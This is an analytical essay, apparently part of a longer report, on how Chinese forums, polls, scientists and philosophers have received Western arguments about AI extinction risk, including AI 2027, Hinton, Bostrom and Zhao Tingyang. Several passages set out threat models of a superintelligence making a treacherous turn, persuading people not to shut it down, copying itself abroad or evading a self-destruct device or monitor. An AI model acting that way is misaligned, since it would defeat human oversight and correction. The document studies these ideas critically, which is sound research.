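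The reviewers thought users were relying on the English original, since hardly anyone had opened the one complete Chinese translation. Users also referred to Aschenbrenner, Amodei, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns about the technology. Some people may have read only AI Era's summary, but its timeline left out China, so anyone complaining about China's role had probably read something else, even if only the other answers.

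The thread is good evidence of the range of opinion but not of how common each opinion was. It had about one answer for every 4,300 views, and people who write answers usually feel strongly. Zhihu had accepted the thread as a trending post and locked it by 7 April, so the answers were quick reactions to a 71-page document.

Moderation may also have skewed the answers. Kannegieter notes that criticism of AI over job losses and scams can appear in Chinese public debate, especially when people present it as responsible governance. But platforms can use AI to detect sensitive words and coded language, and to find viral posts before they spread widely. A Zhihu user who calls an American scenario anti-Chinese has little to fear from moderation, but one who thinks the Chinese government might misuse a superintelligence has reason to keep quiet. Readers therefore can't tell from the thread how many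 people hold the second view.

### Bilibili, Weibo and the missing million

The review covered two Bilibili videos about the scenario, and both had tiny audiences. One, by a user called 7okis, had 105 views, five likes and one comment. 7okis recounted the plot, including most of the early events in China, and compared it to stories by Philip K. Dick and to *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. 7okis covered only the ending in which people slow down and keep control, skipped that ending's protests against the Chinese government, and told viewers to look up the other ending themselves. At the close, 7okis asked viewers whether the story made them shudder or just seemed bizarre.

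The other video, the subtitled excerpt from an American interview about the scenario, had 844 views and no comments, though 34 people saved it. It stops before the part on misalignment, so viewers heard the case that AI could soon speed up its own development, but not why the result might be dangerous.

On Weibo, an account affiliated with Peking University called AI鱼博士 ("Dr AI Fish") presented *AI 2027* as a serious projection, not science fiction. It briefly explained that competition between the United States and China makes it hard to slow down, a point missing from AI Era's timeline. The Tencent columnist who joked about China waking up early called the scenario 唬人 ("scaremongering") but worth reading. The blogger who referred to China as "Big East" raised practical objections, such as shortages of energy and data, and noted that the forecasting site Metaculus and Nvidia's chief executive,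 Jensen Huang, expected slower progress.

The reviewers concluded that audience engagement was consistently low. A year later, Duff estimated in a study for AI Frontiers that *AI 2027* had likely reached over a million readers in China. Both findings can be true because the reviewers looked mainly at the first four days, while Duff had most of a year's coverage to search. The reviewers also had no readership figures for the copies of AI Era's article on Sina Finance and The Paper, which probably had far more readers than a personal blog.

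The early review and Duff's study also measured different things. The review gave weight to likes and comments, which were scarce, while Duff estimated readership. Most items in the review had almost no audience, but the Zhihu thread, a busy discussion, accounted for more than 99% of the countable views. By the time of Duff's study, Zhihu threads on *AI 2027* had nearly 200,000 views. Most of the million in Duff's estimate must therefore have come from elsewhere, presumably from large WeChat accounts and the websites that republished their posts.

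Threads on Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" drew even more views, nearly 280,000. One user wrote that "we are now seconds before this car goes out of control", while the people in the back were still discussing where to eat. One answer can't show how many users agreed. Nobody seems to have published a count of the answers for and against Amodei, which would be more useful than the number of views.

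### Before these essays, mostly science fiction

Well before 2025, Chinese internet users were discussing whether AI might threaten humanity. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) analysed 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers dated from November 2014 to December 2020. The study recorded who wrote each text, which foreign sources it cited, whether it presented AI as a risk or an opportunity, and why.

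Researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote 47% of the WeChat articles, and they often cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Harari's *Homo Deus*. On Zhihu, members of the general public wrote 65% of the answers. They seldom cited foreign books but mentioned *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, mostly when they were worried about AI. Bostrom's book had evidently found readers in China by 2020, but they were mainly people who wrote about AI professionally, while others had picked up the fear of machines from films and television.

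Mao and Shi-Kupfer classed 10.3% of the concerns on WeChat and 9.1% of those on Zhihu as "concerns for humanity". These figures overstate interest in Bostrom's problem, because the category also includes the worry that machines will make people lonelier or less human. Legal and moral responsibility (18.1%), privacy (16.5%) and bias (16.1%) all came up more often than this category on WeChat, as did jobs on Zhihu (11.7%). The percentages for the category don't support Mao and Shi-Kupfer's statement that Zhihu users put more emphasis on the future of humanity than WeChat authors did.

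Science-fiction scenarios in which AI surpasses and threatens people were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018. Users who worried about losing their autonomy often imagined a "strong AI" (强人工智能) that became conscious and then manipulated people, so ordinary users as well as academics commonly linked the term with consciousness. A few users found the idea of being replaced attractive. One was not afraid of AI because they thought moving from carbon-based to silicon-based bodies was probably the only way for civilisation to survive over 100,000 years.

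Only 14% of the Zhihu answers, about 15 in total, included a recommendation, so the sample is small. The most common recommendation was that people should adapt, for example by learning some programming. That makes sense for someone worried about their job, but it wouldn't help against a machine that nobody can switch off.

The study's search terms limit what it can show about views on extinction. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", so they would have missed a thread that simply asked whether AI will kill everyone. They also had to rely on Chinese search engines, whose ranking methods outsiders don't know.

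### Hinton in Shanghai and afterwards

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, went to Shanghai and told the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025 that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). This is, in brief, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Hinton then said that people could not count on turning the machine off, because an AI more intelligent than people would persuade those in charge of the switch to leave it alone. He compared humanity to someone keeping a tiger as a pet, who must either train it never to attack or get rid of it. He proposed that countries set up AI safety institutes to study how to make AI benevolent and share their results. He thought countries could share this research even while they competed, because he regarded making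 AI benevolent as a separate skill from making it clever.

Accounts of how the Chinese public received such warnings conflict. In July 2026, the essay *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn’t*, in Old North Whale Review, stated that Hinton's warnings had rarely led to serious public or industry discussion in China. According to the essay, people talk about AI as a threat to jobs, a way to be more efficient or an opportunity, and others profit from the anxiety by selling courses to office workers. The essay cites the writer Zilan Qian's explanation that mass layoffs at Chinese firms in the 1990s, known as 下岗 (*xiagang*), taught people to go straight to acceptance without resisting first.

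The layoffs might explain why people don't protest about losing their jobs to AI, but they don't explain why people wouldn't fear extinction, a problem the essayist also raises. The claim about serious conversation also seems too strong, since at least tens of thousands of people had looked at the Zhihu threads on *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and some of the answers were thoughtful. The claim may still be true of most people who don't follow technology.

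A New York Times report that appeared in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that many people in China find warnings of doomsday remote and distinctly Western. According to the report, Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. Hinton had argued against this answer in Shanghai. A government that can shut down a national network is better able than most to stop an AI, but only if officials notice the problem in time and the AI hasn't already persuaded them not to act or copied itself abroad.

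By late 2026 Chinese outlets were giving Hinton more space. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha) translated the main parts of an American television interview in *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). In it, Hinton calls AI an alien being and says people in the big technology companies fear that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that nobody knows how to control it. The editors said Chinese discussion of his warnings had been scattered across news stories, excerpts and short videos, and they wanted readers to see how his ideas fit together. If they are right, many people in China knew that Hinton was worried but had never seen his reasons.

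The headline means "China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does". Like the commentary on Bernie Sanders's panel, the article combines a warning about extinction with flattery of Beijing, and a reader could enjoy the flattery without being much troubled by the warning.

Ten days later, the Sina columnist 慢速开箱 (2026) wrote in *辛顿说对AI风险沉默才不负责任，真的是这样吗？* ("Hinton says staying silent about AI risk is what's irresponsible. Is that really so?") that many people's first reaction is to ask whether Hinton is being alarmist (危言耸听). This is one writer's impression, and it conveniently sets up a defence of Hinton, but the columnist probably would not have opened this way if readers had never heard the accusation.

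Jensen Huang had objected that there was no scientific basis for a 10% chance of extinction, and that talk of disaster frightens the public and holds back useful technology. The columnist defended Hinton, replying that Hinton never said AI would certainly destroy humanity. The columnist repeated Hinton's comparison that most people would not get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing, and added that humanity would get no second try after losing control of AI. The comparison shows why a 10% risk is high enough to matter, but it doesn't address Huang's objection that the figure has no scientific basis.

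The columnist also appealed to Hinton's character. Hinton has admitted that he was wrong to predict that AI would replace radiologists, and the columnist thought he therefore deserved a hearing when he said this risk was different. A less sympathetic reader could cite the same mistake as evidence that Hinton overestimates AI. The columnist wrote that Hinton is no 末日论者 ("doomsayer"), evidently expecting that label to count against him.

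At least one Chinese reviewer took a similar line on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 马四维 gives the title as 建成即灭绝, roughly "once built, extinct", and calls it shocking but not a scaremongering sales trick. The review explains the book's claim that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it, so they know how to produce it but don't understand the result. It also mentions the book's demand for a treaty. But the review is on Substack, an American newsletter platform, so it may have had few readers in mainland China.

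### The pause letter, in posts and in a poll

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark helped found, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The news reached Chinese forums within hours. Late on 29 March, a user called 不二如是 (2023) posted *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on a programming forum, describing the letter as very strongly worded and asking the forum's subtitling group to translate it. The post got 2,809 views and four replies.

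A Chinese information security site, Secrss, was more openly sympathetic. It argued that if even the makers of AI can't fully understand, predict or control it, and safety planning hasn't kept up, development may indeed have become an out-of-control (失控) race, applying 失控 to the developers rather than to a machine. The site singled out the signatories Musk, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Harari, whom it introduced as the author of *Sapiens*. These two posts are evidence that Chinese technology readers could learn about the letter quickly, but nobody seems to have collected the larger discussions on Zhihu and Bilibili.

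There is better evidence on whether people agreed with the letter. The Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing organisation run by Zeng Yi, surveyed a Chinese sample about it in 2023. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported the results in its *Survey* the following year. It found that 27.4% of respondents supported the pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. If respondents could choose only one option, about a third wanted some kind of pause.

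In the same poll, 90.81% supported a compulsory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model used in social services. This was probably more popular because it wouldn't require anyone to stop anything. The questionnaire presumably used the broad word 安全 for "safety", so someone who wanted protection from fraud or offensive content could also support the framework without having thought about extinction.

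### What students at two universities think

The Jamestown article mainly reported a new survey of students at China's two most prestigious universities. From 18 to 20 April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. They recruited participants through Treehole (树洞), online platforms open only to each university's current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each through WeChat. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but these students chose to take part, so the real error could be larger.

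The table compares some of their answers with those of American adults in earlier polls, which the researchers used as models or for comparison.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2022–23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | 35% yes (Ipsos) |
| Should the world pause large AI systems for six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | 58–61% yes, 19–23% no (YouGov) |
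| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | 44% very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 70% yes, 21% no (Rethink Priorities) |

The researchers also asked students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. The ranking is therefore evidence that Toby Ord, who would put AI first, holds an unusual view, and not that Chinese students are unusually dismissive of AI risk.

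Students also ranked AI risks by how much each one concerned them. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 26.64% of first choices. Existential risk came second by first choices, and third, behind misinformation, when the researchers combined all the rankings. It ranked ahead of inequality, political tension and bias.

This does not contradict putting AI last among the causes of extinction, because the questions make different comparisons. For example, a student might think there is a 5% chance that nuclear war will wipe out humanity and a 1% chance that AI will. That student would rank AI below nuclear war but could still worry more about extinction than about AI-written fake news, because extinction would be so much worse. Rankings also don't show how likely respondents think each cause is, since someone who thinks all the causes are negligible still has to put them in order.

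The most direct question was whether AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.71% of students disagreed. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers asked how worried students were, but reported the answers as agreement or disagreement that such a threat is possible. A student who thought the danger was real but distant might have answered either way. The comparison with Americans is also shaky, because Rethink Priorities got lower figures than YouGov when it asked about extinction within a set number of years.

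Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people, but only 17% agreed that it could threaten humanity, and another 19% were neutral or unsure. At least 14% of the whole sample, or more than a quarter of those who expected smarter machines, must therefore have rejected the threat. The true share is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone who agreed, was neutral or was unsure also expected smarter machines. Unlike Bostrom, these students accepted that superintelligence is coming but did not think it would be dangerous. The researchers did not ask why. The students might have trusted engineers to solve the problem, expected the government to step in, or never have heard the argument about goals.

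An anecdote from a university class suggests that citing worried experts may not change many minds. A mathematics teacher in China once brought up AI risk, half as a joke, and mentioned a study in which many AI researchers were concerned about existential risk. The students, most of them studying computer science, immediately attacked the study's methods. The teacher attributed their reaction to decades of technology improving life in China. This was only one class, though, and it is reasonable for computer science students to question a survey's methods.

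Other polls also show that people in China are optimistic about AI in general. Ipsos found in 2022 that 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country it polled, and Old North Whale Review cites a figure of over 83% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, against 39% in the United States. But these questions are about AI products or AI in general, and someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. Only about 49% of the students worried little or not at all about how AI might affect their daily lives, compared with 72% of American adults.

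Students at Tsinghua and Peking University do not represent the rest of the country well, as the researchers warn. They are young, highly educated and likely to benefit from new technology, and many will have heard more about AI than a factory worker or a retired teacher. Views differed even between the two universities. Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI, were less likely than Peking University students to think it would overtake people. The survey also predates DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and most of the essays that Duff studied, so opinions may well have changed.

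Some students may also have given the answers they thought were safe. Responses were anonymous, but students had to provide a WeChat ID to get paid. Fear probably had little effect on answers about extinction, which is not a particularly political topic in China. The researchers were more concerned about the questions on regulation and on working with the United States. Most students' answers to both matched the government's position: 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% did not think AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries. The regulation figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often people in China tell pollsters that the government should not regulate something.

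## Chinese scientists and philosophers who took up the arguments

In the 2024 survey, most students at Tsinghua and Peking University rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Several professors at the two universities had been writing about that possibility for years. Some took the idea from Bostrom or Tegmark, while others may have reached it on their own, since stories about rebellious machines are much older than *Superintelligence*.

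Citations are the best evidence of influence, but they only show that an author knew a work. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (2016) ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), an article on a Chinese academic site, cites Russell's suggestion that programmers turn human values into code. It still concludes that machines will not get out of control under present conditions, except in the way that aircraft or dams do. It gives more weight to the risk that a few people will use technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity.

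### The 2021 paper on the risks of AGI

The clearest case of borrowing is the paper by Liu and colleagues on the security risks of AGI. It cites *Superintelligence* at least five times in seven pages. Its reference list gives the English editions of *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*, so Liu and colleagues probably didn't depend on the Chinese translations. The seven authors include Huang Tiejun, who endorsed Russell's book, and Gao Wen, who had lectured China's Politburo on AI in 2018. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government, funded the work.

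Liu and colleagues trace the danger to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to a conscious machine that nobody can control. Doctors who don't know which factors a diagnostic system considered, for example, can judge it only by its statistical record. As examples of unreliability, they cite the Wall Street "flash crash" and a European rocket that failed because a number had more digits than its hardware could handle. Neither involved a machine with aims of its own. Only the conscious machine resembles the one Bostrom describes, because it redesigns itself repeatedly until its abilities far exceed human understanding.

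The paper then sets out how to assess an AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, Liu and colleagues use the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape, which they found in Tegmark's book. Height stands for how hard a task is for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks that computers can already do. The critical point, which is close to Bostrom's crossover, comes when the water reaches AI design, because computers then replace people in AI research.

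When discussing motivation, Liu and colleagues use a weakened form of Bostrom's "treacherous turn". They write that a weak AI is no cause for worry, which leaves out his reason for distrusting a weak machine's good behaviour. They give that reason when discussing behaviour, where they compare people and an AGI to an employer and an agent who can make its own plans, and conclude that early tests cannot show whether the system will stay reliable. Chinese readers of this paper therefore got a central part of the argument that AI Era later cut from its timeline of *AI 2027*.

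The paper also includes all four of Bostrom's ways to give a machine decent motives, along with many of his objections to them. Rules such as Asimov's would need definitions of "harm" and "human", and a reason for ignoring animals and digital minds. A machine told to make people smile might do so by stimulating their facial muscles. A mind that started with acceptable motives might lose them as it became smarter. The paper's conclusion, which calls for a controlled intelligence explosion with the right starting conditions, closely follows the opening of Bostrom's chapter on the control problem.

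The borrowing was sometimes inaccurate. Liu and colleagues call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values. A program would generate rules at random, score them and discard the worst. Bostrom had thought this method unpromising because the search might find something that scores well without doing what people meant. In the next paragraph, Liu and colleagues write that reproducing the way humans acquire values would be extremely difficult and would require emulating a whole brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Substack post surveying three scientists' views, describes this part of the paper as more of a ramble than a research plan. This is probably because Liu and colleagues condensed into a few lines a chapter in which Bostrom goes through such methods one by one.

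Liu and colleagues add ideas of their own to Bostrom's. Besides emphasizing consciousness, they expect AGI to run on a "neurocomputer", a machine that copies the structure of the brain and carries signals as electrical spikes. They think research in the next 20 years might make one possible. Neurocomputers are Huang's field, which may help explain the paper's emphasis on consciousness, since someone who plans to copy a brain has reason to expect that the copy will have a mind.

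They also propose hand-written limits on what an AGI may do and a monitoring system that would interrupt it when it departs from the right values. But a machine capable of a treacherous turn would behave well until interrupting it no longer worked. They want AGI to serve people passively instead of learning on its own initiative, but elsewhere they recommend building it on "meta-learning", or learning how to learn.

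Liu and colleagues admit that China lagged behind the international frontier in this research and that its universities and companies cared more about developing AI than about the security of AGI. The paper's reception fits that complaint, since the journal's web page records 5,784 visits and no citations, though such counters miss a lot. Concordia staff helped translate the paper into English, and the translation brought Bostrom's arguments back to English readers with a Chinese addition about consciousness.

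### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Huang had been thinking about such machines before he wrote with Liu. In January 2015, weeks before the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* came out, he published a newspaper article on whether people could build a "super brain". He thought they could, partly because machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He may have read Bostrom's book, which was already available in English, but his conclusion was much more optimistic. According to the survey of the three scientists, Huang hoped that a super brain would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity could merge into its evolution. He added that nobody yet knew whether it would be an angel or a devil.

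Huang still wanted to build such a machine despite his worries about it. In 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua advised against active research on strong AI, and Huang replied in the next issue of the same magazine that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023. Two years later he said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear, but he didn't withdraw his support for the pause.

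The shield comparison works if defenders have time to respond to each new weapon, which they would not have in Bostrom's fast intelligence explosion. Huang publicly accepted part of the Western case by signing the letter, and he has also called for investing as much in handling risks as in development. But BAAI, the institute he chairs, has not produced much safety research, and its spending reflects these concerns much less than his public statements do.

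Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance together, so that a line plotting safety against capability rises at 45 degrees. The slogan is clear, but the angle means little without a common unit for the two. If researchers halved the unit for capability, the same progress would plot as a line of about 27 degrees.

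Zhou introduced the idea soon after METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an influential post with a similar graph. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that he may have got the idea there. The timing makes this plausible, but a citation would be stronger evidence. A paper by Zhou's group also describes models that keep reflecting on their understanding of human values, which resembles Russell's machine that remains uncertain about what people want. The group may have read Russell or someone influenced by him, or may have reached a similar idea by working on the same problem.

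Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, came to worry about AI largely because of flaws in existing systems. In a 2022 speech, he said researchers had expected to lose control only when robots became about as intelligent as people, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to explain and behave unpredictably, and his most urgent example of harm was fraud using fake videos. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

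On other occasions Zhang has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that an AI with "subjective consciousness" could have catastrophic consequences. According to the survey, the phrase probably means long-term goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan, which would make Zhang's view nearly the same as Bostrom's. That guess is charitable, because Liu and colleagues clearly meant consciousness itself, and Zhang may have too.

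The influence on a few senior figures is clear because they wrote with the Western scientists. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), which warned in *Science* of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. Tsinghua published a full Chinese translation. Co-authoring a warning is a stronger commitment than citing one, but with so many authors, it is unclear who supplied which argument.

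### Zhao Tingyang's safeguards

The best-known Chinese philosopher to write about superintelligence is Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In June 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, devoted an issue of the ChinAI newsletter to translating a long essay by Zhao. According to Ding's summary in *The Bostrom of China?*, the essay first covers four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people growing apart, and AI weapons. It then treats superintelligence as an existential risk and proposes abundant energy, a self-destruct device and a new world political order.

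Ding made the comparison with Bostrom. Zhao returned to the subject in a chapter of a 2020 book, and the English version of the chapter discusses Turing, Gödel and Asimov but never mentions Bostrom. He had probably heard of the debate, since he writes about the "singularity", the supposed point at which machines overtake people. But there is no clear sign that he took his argument from *Superintelligence*, and it differs from Bostrom's at an important step.

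Zhao holds that a machine, however capable, becomes dangerous only when it is aware of itself. He argues that an ordinary computer cannot step outside its own rules, so if someone asked it for the last digit of pi, it would go on calculating forever. Today's language models answer that pi has no last digit, so his test no longer separates people from machines, although passing it doesn't prove that a machine is self-aware.

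Zhao also thinks a self-aware machine would put its own freedom first and would delete any moral code its makers had installed, as it would a virus. Bostrom expects nearly the opposite, that a machine would protect its final goals, good or bad, because it has no deeper self that could reject them. He therefore thinks getting the goals right in advance could work. Zhao thinks that effort is pointless and hopes instead for a mind without desires, like the Monkey King of the novel *Journey to the West*, who stops threatening heaven once he attains Buddhahood. Liu and colleagues, who wanted to give AGI human values, sided with Bostrom.

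Zhao's first safeguard is almost unlimited energy, from very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion, so that people and machines need not compete for it. This could prevent conflict with a machine that needs a fixed amount, but on Bostrom's premises most goals give a machine a reason to keep acquiring more. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. A machine that began with 20 terawatts and doubled its consumption every year would need all of that sunlight after about 13 years. Even with abundant energy, it would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

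The self-destruct device would go off if the AI tried to alter its own program or remove the device. Zhao calls it a "Gödelian" detonator, after Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. It isn't clear how Gödel's proof would help, because a machine can delete a piece of code without proving anything about it. Even a detonator that worked perfectly might never go off, because the machine Bostrom describes would try to keep its goals unchanged. If those goals were bad from the start, it could pursue them without altering that part of its program. It could also write a second AI without a detonator, or persuade someone to remove the device.

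Zhao acknowledges several of these weaknesses. He describes the detonator as a philosopher's fancy and grants that a self-aware AI might find a way around it. He adds that if people had come to depend on the AI, destroying it could be a disaster for them too. He concludes that the only sure method is to forbid the development of an all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. Such a ban would not prevent the danger Bostrom describes if a machine could plan against people without being self-aware.

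Someone would have to enforce the ban, and Zhao proposes *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an ancient Chinese term he uses for a world system in which no country is an outsider. Its first aim would be to reduce the harm people do to one another, and a change would qualify as progress only if everyone gained. He argues that people who each rationally pursue their own interest can still produce an outcome that is bad for all of them, and that no existing political system, including democracy, has solved this problem.

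*Tianxia* is the safeguard that fits Bostrom's premises best, because it could work before a superintelligence exists. A world authority able to stop both OpenBrain and its Chinese rival would remove the pressure to race that *AI 2027* describes. It would be of little use against a machine already stronger than the authority. It could also become the permanent tyranny that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe, and Zhao says little about who would restrain it. There is no sign that such an order could arise within the few years that many developers now expect to have, and Zhao writes that the world does not yet have the kind of politics it needs.

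Zhao kept the plan in a 2022 book of essays. Zhou reports in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* that the book still calls for self-destruct mechanisms and presents *tianxia* as the only system able to manage such risks. Routledge's English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind*, has a 2027 copyright date and adds chapters written after ChatGPT's release.

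### Other philosophers

Zhao's 2020 chapter opens *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a Chinese collection by 17 philosophers and scientists. CITIC, which had also published Bostrom, published the collection. The Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation, developed the book from workshops it had held in China since late 2017. The institute chose the questions, such as what human nature is and which values AI should learn, so the book doesn't fully reflect what Chinese philosophers would have written unprompted.

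Few of the chapter titles refer to extinction, though Li Chenyang's is "The AI Challenge and the End of Humanity". Song Bing, the editor, writes in the introduction that many contributors feared a loss of free will or of purpose in life. Confucian scholars seemed the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly or serve as companions threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. This fear does not depend on people losing the ability to switch the robots off.

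Song also describes a calmer tradition that readily accepts change and uncertainty and doesn't place humans at the centre of the world. She thinks it has strongly affected how people in China approach threats from AI. This tradition is hard to reconcile with Ord's concern for humanity's long-term potential, since someone who sees nothing special about humans may not regard their replacement as a catastrophe. But the book can't show how many people in China think this way.

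Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, writes that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity, but criticises the popular mood of helplessness. In Han's view, people increase their own intellectual abilities as they build better machines, and must now consciously direct their own evolution. This would answer Bostrom only if people could improve as fast as the machines, and brains are much harder to redesign than software.

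### Yang Qingfeng's replies to the doubters

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, has written more persistently about superintelligence than most Chinese academics. In 2024, Yang and Zhou Ying argued that superintelligence was becoming a realistic prospect and could escape control. They also objected to treating alignment as purely a matter of inserting values or finding a technical fix.

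Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, separates three ideas that English speakers often treat as one: the "existential problem" that philosophers discuss, the "ontological risk" that social scientists discuss and the "catastrophic risk" that natural scientists discuss. An ontological risk concerns what kind of beings people are and how they live, so it could arise even if everybody survived. Zhao similarly argues that humanity would lose its sovereignty even to a kind superintelligence. Ord's definition could cover such a loss if it were permanent, but a reader who cared only about extinction would see no danger in it.

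Yang reviews several technical responses. One is to feed models text written by other models until their quality collapses, which would slow progress towards superintelligence. Another is "superalignment", the attempt to align systems more capable than their overseers. Yang thinks this faces a paradox, since the weak would have to defeat the strong. Yang also reports that the proposer of the "Gödel bomb" has abandoned it.

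Yang's alternative is to make "humans as ends" the machine's highest principle. When people order it to shut down, it should shut itself down without arguing or copying itself. A machine with that principle would be safer than one with a bomb inside it. But getting the principle into the machine requires solving the alignment problem, and the principle might not be enough. A machine that was sure it knew what was good for people could decide that they were better off with it running. Yang's proposal lacks the uncertainty that gives Russell's robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

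Yang published *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025) in *Social Sciences in China*, one of China's leading journals. The article disputes the view that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are stages of one continuous development. Yang argues that a superintelligence would no longer be a tool, so people could not expect to manage it as they manage tools. The article draws on I. J. Good and Hinton, and develops Zhao's idea that AI brings an "upgrade of existence". Yang says that very few scholars discuss superintelligence, and names Bostrom as one of them. Yang writes the name as 鲍斯彻姆, whereas the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* uses 波斯特洛姆, which is a small hint that Yang knew of him from another source.

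At the end of the article, Yang suggests that people may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God when told to sacrifice his son. This is far from Bostrom's view, and such trust would be very dangerous if the machine might make a treacherous turn.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more practical proposal in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report for a forum at that year's World AI Conference. They want people and superintelligences to make "intelligent contracts". Software would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend any that arose and leave the final decision to humans. They note that alliances states form out of necessity break down when one member grows strong enough to leave, but say an alliance between people and superintelligences would be different because both sides would benefit. But a superintelligence that no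 longer needed people would, like the stronger state, be able to leave.

Yang's 2026 book is closer to the Western argument. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Yang sees the main danger in a machine's "autonomous logic" rather than in malevolence, and warns that even an aligned system could cause disaster by pursuing human goals without limit. Zhao recommended the book but added that every strategy for dealing with superintelligence may fail.

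Many Chinese scholars doubt that the subject deserves this attention. Yang (2026), in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), answers those who call superintelligence new industry rhetoric or a form of entertainment. Yang agrees that companies use the media to promote it and that this can do harm, but argues that focusing on the publicity distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence. That is a fair reason for philosophers to study superintelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one, and Yang had expressly declined to argue that point in the *Social Sciences in China* article. Yang's group released an earlier report on the subject, *ASI: The Minority Report*, in Shanghai in April 2025.

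## The case that AI doom is Western alarmism

Yang was answering people who call superintelligence hype. Others writing in China have dismissed the danger for different reasons. They have traced the fear to films, called the danger too distant to worry about, suspected that the warnings serve American interests, or argued that AI only does what its makers designed it to do. A good reply to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

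### Fear learned from films

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, made a detailed case against science fiction in *The Deviation of Hermeneutics* (2022). He starts with the practical needs of filmmakers. Real AI is mostly mathematics, and audiences would not sit through a five-minute explanation of convolutional neural networks, so screenwriters turn the AI into a character with a face and a personality. This works well as drama because audiences readily imagine a mind in anything that looks human, but it teaches them almost nothing about the technology.

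Xu thinks viewers pick up three false beliefs: that AI normally means a humanoid robot, that it can easily talk and sympathise with people, and that great computing power gives it a god's-eye view of the world. The third belief matters most for Bostrom's argument. In the film *I, Robot*, a central computer calculates that it must eliminate some people for the good of humanity. Xu replies that the ability to calculate does not amount to knowledge. The computer allocates the world's resources as if people only consumed them, without accounting for what people produce or for the fact that ageing populations shrink. To do better, it would need a model of the world built from human knowledge, so Xu concludes that no AI can exceed the current limits of human wisdom.

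He sees the influence of such films in the publicity around Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, and in the campaign against "killer robots". He argues that people would still decide where an armed drone flies and what it may attack, and he finds it hard to imagine any organisation wanting a weapon entirely outside human control.

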